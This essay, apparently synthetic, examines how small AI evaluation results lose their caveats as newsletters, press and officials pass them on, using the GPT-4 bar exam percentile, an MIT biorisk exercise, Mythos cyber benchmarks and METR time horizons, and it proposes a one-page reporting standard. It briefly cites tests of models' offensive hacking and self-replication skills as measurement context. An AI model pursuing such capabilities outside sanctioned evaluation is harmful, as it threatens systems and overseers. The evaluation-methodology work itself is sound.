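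Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled its 2026 publication on the change *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Results on Zero Energy can't establish a step change in the sense used here, because the institute has published scores for only three models on it, all from OpenAI and none of them Mythos Preview. The institute also can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the move from 3 takeovers in 10 attempts in April to 12 in 12 in November doesn't measure the rate of progress.

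A better link between the spring and the autumn comes from CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios developed by the security company Irregular. Epoch confirmed with Irregular in June that scores from different laboratories were comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the two most recent results, and Epoch's appendix gives the others:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios completed |
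|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as Mythos Preview only five months later. Neither Sol nor Astra solved any of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real systems, so those tasks can still be used to measure progress in later models. ExploitBench clearly showed Mythos Preview's lead in May, but it can't measure further improvement now that Astra has a perfect score.

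## How do small results become public and policy beliefs?

The engineer claimed in the post about the billing software that AI coding ability had more than tripled, and may have mentioned the ten jobs further down. A newsletter might quote only the first sentence, a newspaper might quote the newsletter, and an official preparing a briefing might read only the newspaper. Even if everyone is honest, each person shortens the previous version, and the details they cut are often the ones a reader needs to judge the claim, such as the number of items, the attempt budget, the checker and the baseline.

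Several well-known claims are documented well enough to trace how they spread. In most cases, the original document stated the important limits, but later versions left them out. The corrections often lost details in the same way.

### The top 10% of which test takers?

In March 2023, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, which OpenAI placed in the bottom 10%.

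The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the one it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a possible source. The researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam mentioned a percentile only in a footnote to a draft paper, and took it from a chart for one recent exam. The figure fits a chart from Illinois for February 2019.

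February is an unusual month for the bar exam, because many of the people who take it then have already failed in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. The median score was about 264 on a February chart and about 282 on a July one, so GPT-4 was 34 points above the first median but only 16 above the second. Martínez estimated its percentile against three other groups:

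| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took the July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a normal curve. The figure for people who passed is a range because Martínez's abstract and results table give different numbers. The essay percentiles could be too high because the graders compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland instead of using the official guidelines, and none of them were formally trained to mark the exam.

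GPT-4 still improved greatly on GPT-3.5. Pass marks range from 260 to 272, and GPT-3.5 scored far below all of them, while GPT-4 scored well above. Martínez calls the gain "clearly an impressive leap", but the choice of comparison group made it look larger. Against July takers, GPT-3.5 would have ranked below the 10th percentile, so GPT-4's gain was between 58 and 68 percentile points, not 80.

The choice of exam mattered too. The 80-point gain on the bar exam was the largest in OpenAI's table of exam results. On three writing exams in the same table, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5, and on one mathematics competition it did slightly worse. OpenAI published all of these results but put only the bar exam result in the abstract.

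### How the figure changed as it spread

In the week of GPT-4's release, Karen Sloan of Reuters reported the claim that it had passed the bar exam. She noted that two of the four researchers behind the study worked for Casetext, a legal technology company. Casetext sold a product built on GPT-4, and its article about the study listed coverage in *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Late Show*. Illinois Tech, another researcher's university, published *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. Andreas Oranje then discussed the claim in *The Bar Examiner*, the magazine of the organisation that writes the exam.

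| Version | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' footnote | "approaching the 90th percentile of test-takers" | Refers to a chart for one exam |
| OpenAI | "around the top 10% of test takers" | No mention of the chart |
| Sloan | "in the 90th percentile of actual test takers" | No longer approximate |
| Illinois Tech | "75 percent on the bar exam" | Seems to present the multiple-choice result as the whole exam |
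| Oranje | 90th percentile on the Multistate Bar Examination | Applies the percentile to the multiple-choice half only |

Oranje's version was more accurate than most, apparently by accident, since Martínez put GPT-4 at the 86th percentile on that half. Sloan's opening claim, that AI could now outperform most law school graduates, also still holds after the correction if first-time takers fairly represent graduates. Other errors came from copying. The legal website Enjuris reprinted part of OpenAI's table without the signs that marked the percentiles as approximate, and changed the one for SAT mathematics from 89th to 93rd.

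The correction reached the press only eleven weeks after the original claim, when Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) covered an early version of Martínez's paper on 31 May. Two of the original researchers told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They considered it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. They also promised to clear up "points of confusion" in the final paper. When a journal published Martínez's paper in March 2024, Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* presented the finding as new.

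Some coverage of the correction introduced new mistakes. Fast Company Middle East's headline, *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, cast doubt on whether GPT-4 had passed, but the article reported a score 25 points above the highest pass mark it listed. The article also stated that the original researchers had not reported a percentile, but they had reported one in a footnote.

Another row of OpenAI's table seems to have reached *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The paper gives calculus questions as one example of rapid progress. GPT-3.5 "scored below most humans" on them, while GPT-4 scored "around the median human level". This matches OpenAI's percentiles for AP Calculus BC, an advanced exam for American secondary-school students. The "humans" were students who had chosen to take that exam. Most adults would do much worse, so describing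 the students as "humans" made both models look less capable than they were.

### One hour in a classroom

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described an exercise at MIT in which three groups of three or four people with no relevant technical background spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave many relevant answers. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous biological agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, once scientists had credibly identified those agents.

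In their methods section, Soice and colleagues describe their work as "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise couldn't show how much the chatbots added to what was already online. The participants had heard experts talk about biological risks, which may have helped them ask good questions. They did no laboratory work. The researchers also wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process, although they blamed this more on gaps in public knowledge than on the chatbots.

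In February 2025, Senators Ted Budd and Edward Markey introduced a bill that would require the US health department to prepare a strategy for AI-related threats to public health. The background section of Senator Ted Budd's office's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025) cites the exercise. The wording is close to the paper's own summary, but there are two important changes:

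| Soice and colleagues | Senator Ted Budd's office |
|---|---|
| AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release" such viruses | A study "found" that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop" them |

The new wording presents a warning about the future as a present finding, and its verb, "develop", suggests practical work that nobody had attempted. The release doesn't mention the exercise's size or length, its lack of a comparison group, or that it was 20 months old and had used models from early 2023. The Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill* repeated the claim about the study with few changes.

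Better summaries of the evidence already existed. Two months before the senators' release, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in its methods and transparency. It concluded that the models of the time did not seem to pose an immediate risk.

A year later, a much stronger test measured what novices could do, not just what chatbots would tell them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to work with AI models (77 people) or with the internet alone (76). Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The main analysis counted the 25 people who attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions as not having completed the tasks, so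 the researchers couldn't improve the result by ignoring people who gave up.

People retelling this result could easily leave out its limits. If 10% of people with only the internet could complete the tasks, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with Fisher's test only if about 30% of those with AI could complete them. It would usually miss a rise from 10% to 15%. The trial also tested novices with models from mid-2025, so saying "AI doesn't help people do dangerous biology" would exaggerate as much as the senators' sentence did.

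### Two sides of the Mythos argument

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported full success in 72.4% of runs on the Firefox test, but in only 4.4% without the two easy flaws. One commentator told readers that the previous model could turn a Firefox bug into a serious attack 1% of the time and that Mythos Preview could do it 72% of the time. This presented 72% as the success rate for Firefox bugs in general, and left out both the 4.4% result and the browser defences missing from the test.

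An online critic pointed out both omissions and used them as an example of hype, but did not mention that even without the two flaws, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control far more often than Claude Opus 4.6. The critic also cited an independent analysis in which much smaller open models supposedly found many of the same vulnerabilities. If this was AISLE's test, it covered only two of the flaws Anthropic described, and Fort had picked out the relevant code for the models.

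One reader replied that the critic scrutinised the case for rapid progress more strictly than the case against it. This was fair, because the critic had examined the conditions of Anthropic's test closely but accepted the other result without mentioning its conditions. The reader also doubted that Anthropic discussed its models' dangers mainly as advertising, since companies don't usually promote products by publishing long documents about their faults. Anthropic published the 4.4% figure itself, which supports this point.

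Press coverage of AISLE's result had a similar problem. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* opened by reporting that two new studies suggested small, openly available models could reproduce most of the analyses Anthropic had presented. Only AISLE's study provided evidence about small open models. The other, by Vidoc Security, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are neither small nor open.

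Further down, The Decoder explained that Fort had given the models code snippets and that most of them had also reported flaws in the repaired code. It added that Mythos Preview might still be better at building working exploits, the skill that later showed the strongest evidence of a jump. The full article gave readers most of what they needed to judge the claim, but the headline gave a very different impression.

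### METR's chart on the news

On 25 February 2026, Coast FM published a Sky News story about METR's time horizons under the title *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. The story told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, and that the result for Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the mood from feverish to panicked.

Doubling a model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time) doesn't make it twice as good in any ordinary sense. With METR's formula and the slope it found for Opus 4.6, a doubling raises the chance of success on a given task from 50% to only about 60%.

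The story explained the 50% threshold further down and argued that a business run by an AI that completed only half its tasks wouldn't last long. But the 50% applies only to tasks as long as the model's horizon, and Opus 4.6 did much better on shorter ones. The warning was meant to restrain the claim, but it made the model sound less capable than METR had found it to be.

Coast FM also quoted METR's Joel Becker on the uncertainty of the Opus 4.6 estimate, then suggested that progress might be accelerating but "could just as easily be slowing down". One model's result couldn't settle that question, but METR's chart has many more points. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, so a slowdown was much less likely than an acceleration.

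The White House had used the same figure a month earlier. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reported that the length of tasks AI can complete had been "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years". Its description was too broad because it left out the 50% threshold and the fact that METR's tasks mostly involve software. It took the rate from a ten-month-old METR article, so the rate was probably too slow for recent models.

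The council did include an important caveat just before the claim about doubling, noting that AI agents were "currently unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves". It was less careful with the coding benchmark SWE-bench. It reported that performance "jumped from 4 percent to 72 percent" between 2023 and 2024, but didn't explain whether the two scores came from the same harness, attempt budget and set of problems.

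An official body can state a result and its limits together, as Britain's AI Security Institute does in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute describes tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. It reports that several of these skills are improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments", and adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could copy itself. Because the first caveat is in the same sentence as the result, a journalist could still cut it, but only deliberately.

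A missing detail made GPT-4 look better than it was on the bar exam and worse than it was at calculus, so these errors can overstate or understate ability. These cases can't show how often such limits are left out, because people are more likely to notice and investigate claims that went wrong.

### When is weak evidence enough to act on?

Officials who ignore small tests and wait for large ones may miss real progress, because AI has often improved faster than experts expected. The UK government noted in 2023 that the pace of progress had surprised forecasters and machine-learning experts, although some areas had fallen short of predictions. Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's time horizons was also far too low. Someone who dismissed GPT-4's bar exam result as hype would have missed a real change, since GPT-4 passed comfortably and came only months after a model that had failed badly.

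Acting only on large trials would also mean always acting on evidence about older models. The biology trial needed 39 sessions, followed by analysis and writing. By the time its results appeared in February 2026, the models it had tested were more than six months old. At a doubling every four months, software horizons would have roughly tripled in that time, though biology skills needn't improve at the same rate.

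How much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that chatbots give novices real help with dangerous work, and then they hear about a classroom exercise like the one at MIT. Chatbots usually give fluent, relevant answers, so the exercise might look alarming 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, raising the probability from 10% to about 14%.

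Suppose that, if the danger is real, either of two policies would prevent $50 million in losses. Preparing a strategy costs $1 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 2%. A broad restriction on AI models costs $20 million, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. The exercise raises the probability from 10% to 14%, which shouldn't change either decision because both figures are above 2% and below 40%. But if officials read in a summary that a study "found" the danger, they may treat the probability as 50% or more and choose the restriction.

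The senators' proposals were closer to the cheap policy. Senator Edward Markey's office (2023) had announced two bills in July 2023, one requiring an assessment of AI's risks to biosecurity and the other a preparedness strategy. The announcement referred to growing warnings but didn't name the MIT exercise. The strategy bill was a reasonable response to weak evidence, even if the later description of that evidence was poor. The risk assessment could also have produced better evidence.

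Soice and colleagues recommended some more demanding measures, including independent tests of every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its public release and the removal of the most dangerous publications from training data. They argued that the removal would affect under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. If that is right, removing them might be worthwhile even if the probability of danger is fairly low, but a classroom exercise couldn't establish how large the danger is or how much the removal would reduce it.

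Officials who act on weak evidence can change course more easily if they record what that evidence was. An official who noted in 2025 that one claim rested on an hour-long exercise with no comparison group would have recognised the 2026 trial as much better evidence on whether AI helps novices. Someone who had read only that a study "found" chatbots could help would have seen two studies that seemed to disagree, with no reason to give one more weight.

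## What should a small evaluation report at the least?

An official can record how weak a piece of evidence is only if the people who ran the test published the details. For a small test, those details fit on one page. The table below is an example for the billing company, assuming its engineers reran the old model and read the answers by hand.

| Entry | The billing company's answer | Mistake it prevents |
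|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new model completes more of our coding jobs than the old one | Treating a purchasing test as a measure of AI progress |
| Items and source | Ten different jobs from our own records | Counting repeats or near-duplicates as separate evidence |
| How we chose them | An engineer picked them before either model ran | Building the test from the old model's failures |
| Model and harness | Exact versions, instructions, tools and time limit | Crediting the model with an improvement in the tools |
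| Attempts and cost | One attempt per job, about $2 each | Comparing one try with five |
| Checker and its errors | Software tests; an engineer read all 20 answers and agreed with every verdict | Rewarding convincing mistakes |
| Negative controls | The tests rejected all ten unrepaired programs | Trusting a checker that accepts everything |
| Baseline | The old model, rerun this week under the same conditions | Using a score from last year's notes |
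| Every result | Old model: jobs 3 and 8. New model: all except 1, 5 and 9. We tested no others | Publishing only the best of several results |
| Interval | Old 3% to 56%, new 35% to 93% (exact, 95%) | Mistaking a lucky score for a precise one |
| Sample transcripts | Two successes and one failure, drawn at random | Mistaking the best output for a typical one |

The claim comes first because the other entries can only be judged against it. Ten jobs from one company's records are suitable items for deciding which model that company should buy, but they seem poorly suited to the claim in the engineer's original post, which was about AI coding ability in general.

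The name of a test isn't enough to identify its items. In its report on o3, OpenAI used ProtocolQA, an existing benchmark, but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended, so o3's score isn't directly comparable with an older model's multiple-choice score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, say such changes can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can't follow them unless the developer documents them well.

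The harness entry matters for a similar reason. Epoch AI ran one benchmark 16 times, got an average of 0.55 with a margin of 0.03, and found that other testers had published different scores. It attributed the discrepancy to differences in settings but couldn't trace them, because testers often don't report their prompt or how much randomness they allowed.

The report should also say what its error bars represent. Epoch's charts show one standard error on either side of the score, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. That is a legitimate choice, but a reader who mistakes the bars for 95% intervals will think the scores are about twice as precise as they are.

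### Letting software do the statistics

If a tester publishes the result for every item, anyone can calculate the rest. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does this from a table with one row per item and model. It returns a sentence giving the gap between two models, an interval, a p-value and the number of items. It can also group repeated runs of the same item, so that 250 runs of ten items aren't counted as 250 separate items.

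For tests of up to 12 items, one of the library's methods tries every combination of swapping or keeping the two models' results on each item. With ten jobs, there are 1,024 combinations. On the results in the table above, the method would give a p-value of 6.25%, the same as McNemar's exact test.

The library also prints a bootstrap interval for the gap, but Bowyer and colleagues found such intervals unreliable on tests this small. A simple bootstrap on these ten jobs gives an interval of 20 to 80 points, which excludes zero even though the exact test finds no significant difference. The engineers would do better to report the p-value and an exact or Wilson interval for each model.

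Another of its functions corrects for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas applied it to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, and after correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and each would have had a p-value of roughly 2% to 3% if tested alone, so they were not significant only because of the correction. The "every result" entry should therefore include how many models the engineers tried. If they tried five and wrote about the best two, a reader needs to correct for ten pairs.

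The library makes the arithmetic easy, but Chandrahas warns that it can't fix a comparison whose scores came from different test conditions.

### What existing standards ask for

STREAM is the closest existing standard to this page. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in writing it. It covers how AI developers report benchmarks of chemical and biological ability when they publish reports with new models. It has 28 criteria in six groups, though some are alternatives to each other, and it comes with a three-page template. To meet the standard, a developer has to give the number of items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. If people graded the answers, the developer also has to report how often the graders agreed.

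Some criteria are sensible for a company deciding whether a model is safe to sell but go well beyond what a start-up needs. Under these criteria, developers state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, predict how models will perform in the near future, and say how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

STREAM is less demanding in other respects. Its summary checklist has no entry for negative controls or cost. It calls for a comparison with human performance or an explained alternative, but not specifically with the previous model under the same budget. A developer could therefore meet every criterion without giving readers what they need to judge whether the new model was a jump. STREAM also covers only the quality of the reporting, so an honest account of a poor test would pass.

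The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from Zhu and colleagues, fills part of this gap. It lists what benchmark developers should report, including intervals, baselines, and the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 sets out practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and offers findings on the reliability of agents. NIST's AI 800-3, the statistical report by Keller and colleagues, contains methods rather than rules. NIST demonstrated these methods on 22 models and three benchmarks.

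Governments expect more of the largest developers. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security, and California enacted SB 53 the same year.

| Standard | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Details of chemical and biological benchmarks | Nobody; developers can adopt it |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Sound tasks and checkers, intervals, baselines, known flaws | Nobody |
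| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Good practice in automated benchmark tests | Nobody |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Nothing; it offers statistical methods | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | A report to the EU's AI Office with evaluation methods, results and random samples of outputs | Companies that sign it, for models the EU classes as posing systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | A public summary of assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million |

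Signing the EU code is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires the makers of such models to evaluate them. SB 53 carries civil penalties, but a company can comply with a summary that omits most of the entries on the page above. Both sets of rules concern severe risks, so they also don't cover a large company's claim that its new model writes better invoices.

Small tests also fall outside much of the official guidance. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. All three exclusions affect the billing company, which built its own test of agents and needs to interpret the score.

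NIST's August draft is closer to what a small evaluation needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. NIST (2026) asked for comments from people who run tests and from people who use evaluation reports, including business decision-makers and procurement specialists.

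### What testers report now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Those papers had passed expert review, so blog posts are unlikely to do better on average.

The largest developers publish much more, but their reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote the reports, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose without a checklist, not whether they would follow one.

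Critics of these reports say a more serious problem than missing details is that companies often publish a set of scores and conclude that a model isn't dangerous, without explaining how the scores support that conclusion or what score would have changed it. The number of attempts allowed can by itself change a score greatly. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. A reader who doesn't know which score the company relied on can't tell whether its conclusion follows, though the conclusion may still be correct.

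Small testers sometimes do well. The day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) posted its results on a set of programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building websites. They gave the number of tasks (21) and runs (63), the total cost and the median time:

| Model | Median time | Cost of all runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.4 minutes | $75 | 58 |
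| Claude Opus 5 | 9.7 minutes | $120 | 58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.8 minutes | $146 | 57 |

The post's headline called Fable 5.1 "a new best", and the text explained that it tied with Opus 5 on accuracy and was cheaper and faster. Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. With three runs per task, the one it never passed must account for three of its five failures. Readers can work this out only because the post gives the number of both tasks and runs. This breakdown also shows that the test had little left to measure in the best models.

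Fewer reports give an error rate for their checker, though it can be stated simply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites the figure that OpenAI published for GDPval, its test of professional work. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI warned that the grader could not fully replace them. From this, a reader can judge roughly how much to trust the grader, but not whether its errors favour one model over another, which matters most in a comparison.

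### Epoch's test of its own work, on one page

Epoch AI's test of whether models can do its staff's jobs is a good case to try the page on, because Epoch is careful and the test is small. Epoch published a first report in October 2026 and a second, on newer models, in November. Most people will have heard of the test through two newsletters that summarised the October report, one by Mantell and Stewart and one by Hong and colleagues, so the table fills in the page from those. Its last column lists what the newsletters omit, though the full reports may contain it.

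| Entry | Stated | Missing from the newsletters |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether models can do Epoch's work to the standard it sets for staff | |
| Items and source | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, in five areas | Why these 11 |
| How Epoch chose them | It removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do | Whether it settled the rest before testing |
| Model and harness | Model names; each had a workspace, a Google account and about the context a new hire gets | Reasoning settings and time limits |
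| Attempts and cost | One attempt per task, no human help | Cost |
| Checker and its errors | A rubric based on what Epoch expects of employees | How often two graders would agree |
| Negative controls | | Scores for deliberately flawed work |
| Baseline | Six models on the same tasks, against the employee standard | Scores for real staff work, graded blind |
| Every result | Averages for six models in five areas | Scores for each task |
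| Interval | | Any interval |
| Sample transcripts | A cluttered chart and a badly designed experiment | Outputs drawn at random |

The examples are informative even though Epoch picked them. In the experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A harness entry is meant to catch this sort of mistake.

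Epoch removed the chart-making task after seeing results, which is a form of item selection, but it disclosed the removal, so a reader can estimate the effect. If the task had counted as a twelfth item and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The removal makes the models look slightly worse. The test also can no longer show that this part of the job is largely solved, so it helps that Epoch said so separately.

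The missing entries barely weaken Hong's November finding that no model met the employee standard on any task. If the November test also had 11 tasks, a model that failed all of them could have a true success rate of up to 24% on similar work, so it might complete an occasional task but couldn't plausibly do the job reliably. Lenient grading can't explain the failures, because it would have made the models look better. The main alternative explanation is very strict grading, and blind grading of work by Epoch's own staff would test it.

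A report that compares models should also give each model's score on every task, because the averages alone don't show whether the gap is significant. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in November, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose there were 11 tasks and each model's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. If we treat the two sets of scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the gap is about −1 to 35 points. If the models tended to score low on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, a paired comparison gives an interval of about 4 to 30 points.

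Comparisons across months would be even easier to misuse. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65% in October and Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November, which looks like a leap in a few weeks. To claim a leap, a reader would have to know that the tasks, graders and harness stayed the same, and how much two gradings of the same work differ.

### Would a standard change behaviour?

McCaslin and colleagues point to medicine and the social sciences as fields that have benefited from reporting standards. The best-known is CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed evidence on more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. So a checklist probably helps modestly when journals only endorse it.

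Declaring the main outcome in advance may have a larger effect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials beforehand, two of 25 found one. Registration probably explains part of the fall, because it stops researchers from picking whichever outcome looks best. But treatments may also have become harder to improve on in the later period.

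Reporting rules have much less effect when nobody checks that they are followed. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, with the trials' registered plans. In 58 of the trials, the researchers had left out outcomes they had promised to report or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

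AI evaluation has weaker institutions than medicine. Engineers can publish blog posts without an editor's review, and nobody can fine a start-up for leaving out an interval. Giving anyone that power would be a mistake, since most of these posts are harmless and many are useful. Any enforcement will have to come from the people who pass results on or act on them. A newsletter can decline to repeat a claim of a step change that comes without a baseline. A company choosing between two suppliers can ask both to fill in the page, and write the answers into the contract. Epoch's benchmark reviews also apply some pressure, because a public verdict of "not enough information" is embarrassing.

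A dishonest tester could fill in the page with false answers. The page would still help a little, because a specific false statement is easier to expose than a vague impression. If the page says "An engineer picked the jobs before either model ran", a colleague may know whether that's true. Most testers are honest, though, and leave out the attempt budget because it didn't occur to them that anyone would need it.

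### Secret items, dangerous tasks and deadlines

A tester can write the page without publishing the test items, which could otherwise leak into training data. The billing company can describe each of the ten jobs in a sentence, print in full one that it doesn't intend to use again, and label the results "job 1" to "job 10".

The company can also prove later that it didn't change the test items. Before running the models, an engineer puts them in a file with the checker and publishes the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file but that reveals nothing useful about the contents. An auditor who is later shown the file can recalculate the code, which would be different if even one character had changed. A tester could still prepare several files and show only the convenient one, unless the tester publishes all the codes somewhere that keeps a record.

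A full account of a test on biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. This seems right for a large developer. A small team that tests models on hazardous tasks may not have access to an institute, but a short statement signed by an outside specialist would be a reasonable substitute. Either way, readers have to trust someone other than the party with a product to sell.

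Deadlines are a weaker excuse than they seem. Developers write their reports on what McCaslin and colleagues call "aggressive commercial schedules", which makes mistakes more likely, but Kryukov and Petrov published their post within a day. Most of the page stays the same from one model to the next, so a team can write it once, before the release, and add the results afterwards. Writing it first also commits the team to the claim and the items before anyone knows the score.

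Reading the answers by hand takes time, but it is the entry most likely to change the conclusion. A tester with one spare hour should use it to read answers rather than to refine the interval.

### More evidence for stronger claims

It would be silly to demand all 11 entries from someone who posts an amusing failure. A requirement like that would mostly silence casual testers, who often notice things first. The amount of reporting should depend on the claim:

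| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The model did this once | The output, the model, how someone confirmed the result, and roughly how many attempts failed |
| It succeeds this often | The whole page except the baseline |
| It is better than the old model | The whole page, with both models' results on every item |
| This is a step change | The page for several earlier models as well, their release dates, and the trend calculated without the new model |
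| It can't do this dangerous thing | The whole page, the effort the testers made to bring out the ability, the highest success rate the data allow, and the result that would have changed their conclusion |

For a formal proof, readers need little beyond the first row. The last row is the most demanding because of the risk of under-elicitation and because people may rely on the answer when deciding whether to release a model.

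The obvious way around these grades is to meet the lowest one and let readers infer the highest. For example, a developer can publish one astonishing video, claim only that the model made it, and wait for others to call it a leap. No checklist prevents that, but a journalist who has this one can respond by asking for the old model's attempt at the same prompt.

The billing company's evidence reaches the third row. The engineer could post, "On ten of our own billing jobs, one try each, the new model completed seven and the old one two." That sentence is short enough for a newsletter to copy whole, and it includes the number of items, their source, the attempt budget and the baseline.
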